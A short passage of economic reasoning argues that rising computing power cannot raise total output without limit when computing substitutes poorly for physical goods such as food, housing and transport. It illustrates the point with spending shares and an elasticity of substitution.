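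A more serious problem is that doubling computing does not double the value of output. Suppose people always spend half their income on computing and half on physical goods whose quantity no longer grows. Computing then has to double twice a month for total output to double once a month, and the room for improvement runs out in less than three years. If computing is a poor substitute for food, housing and transport, the limit is much tighter. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output could double only once, however cheap computing became.
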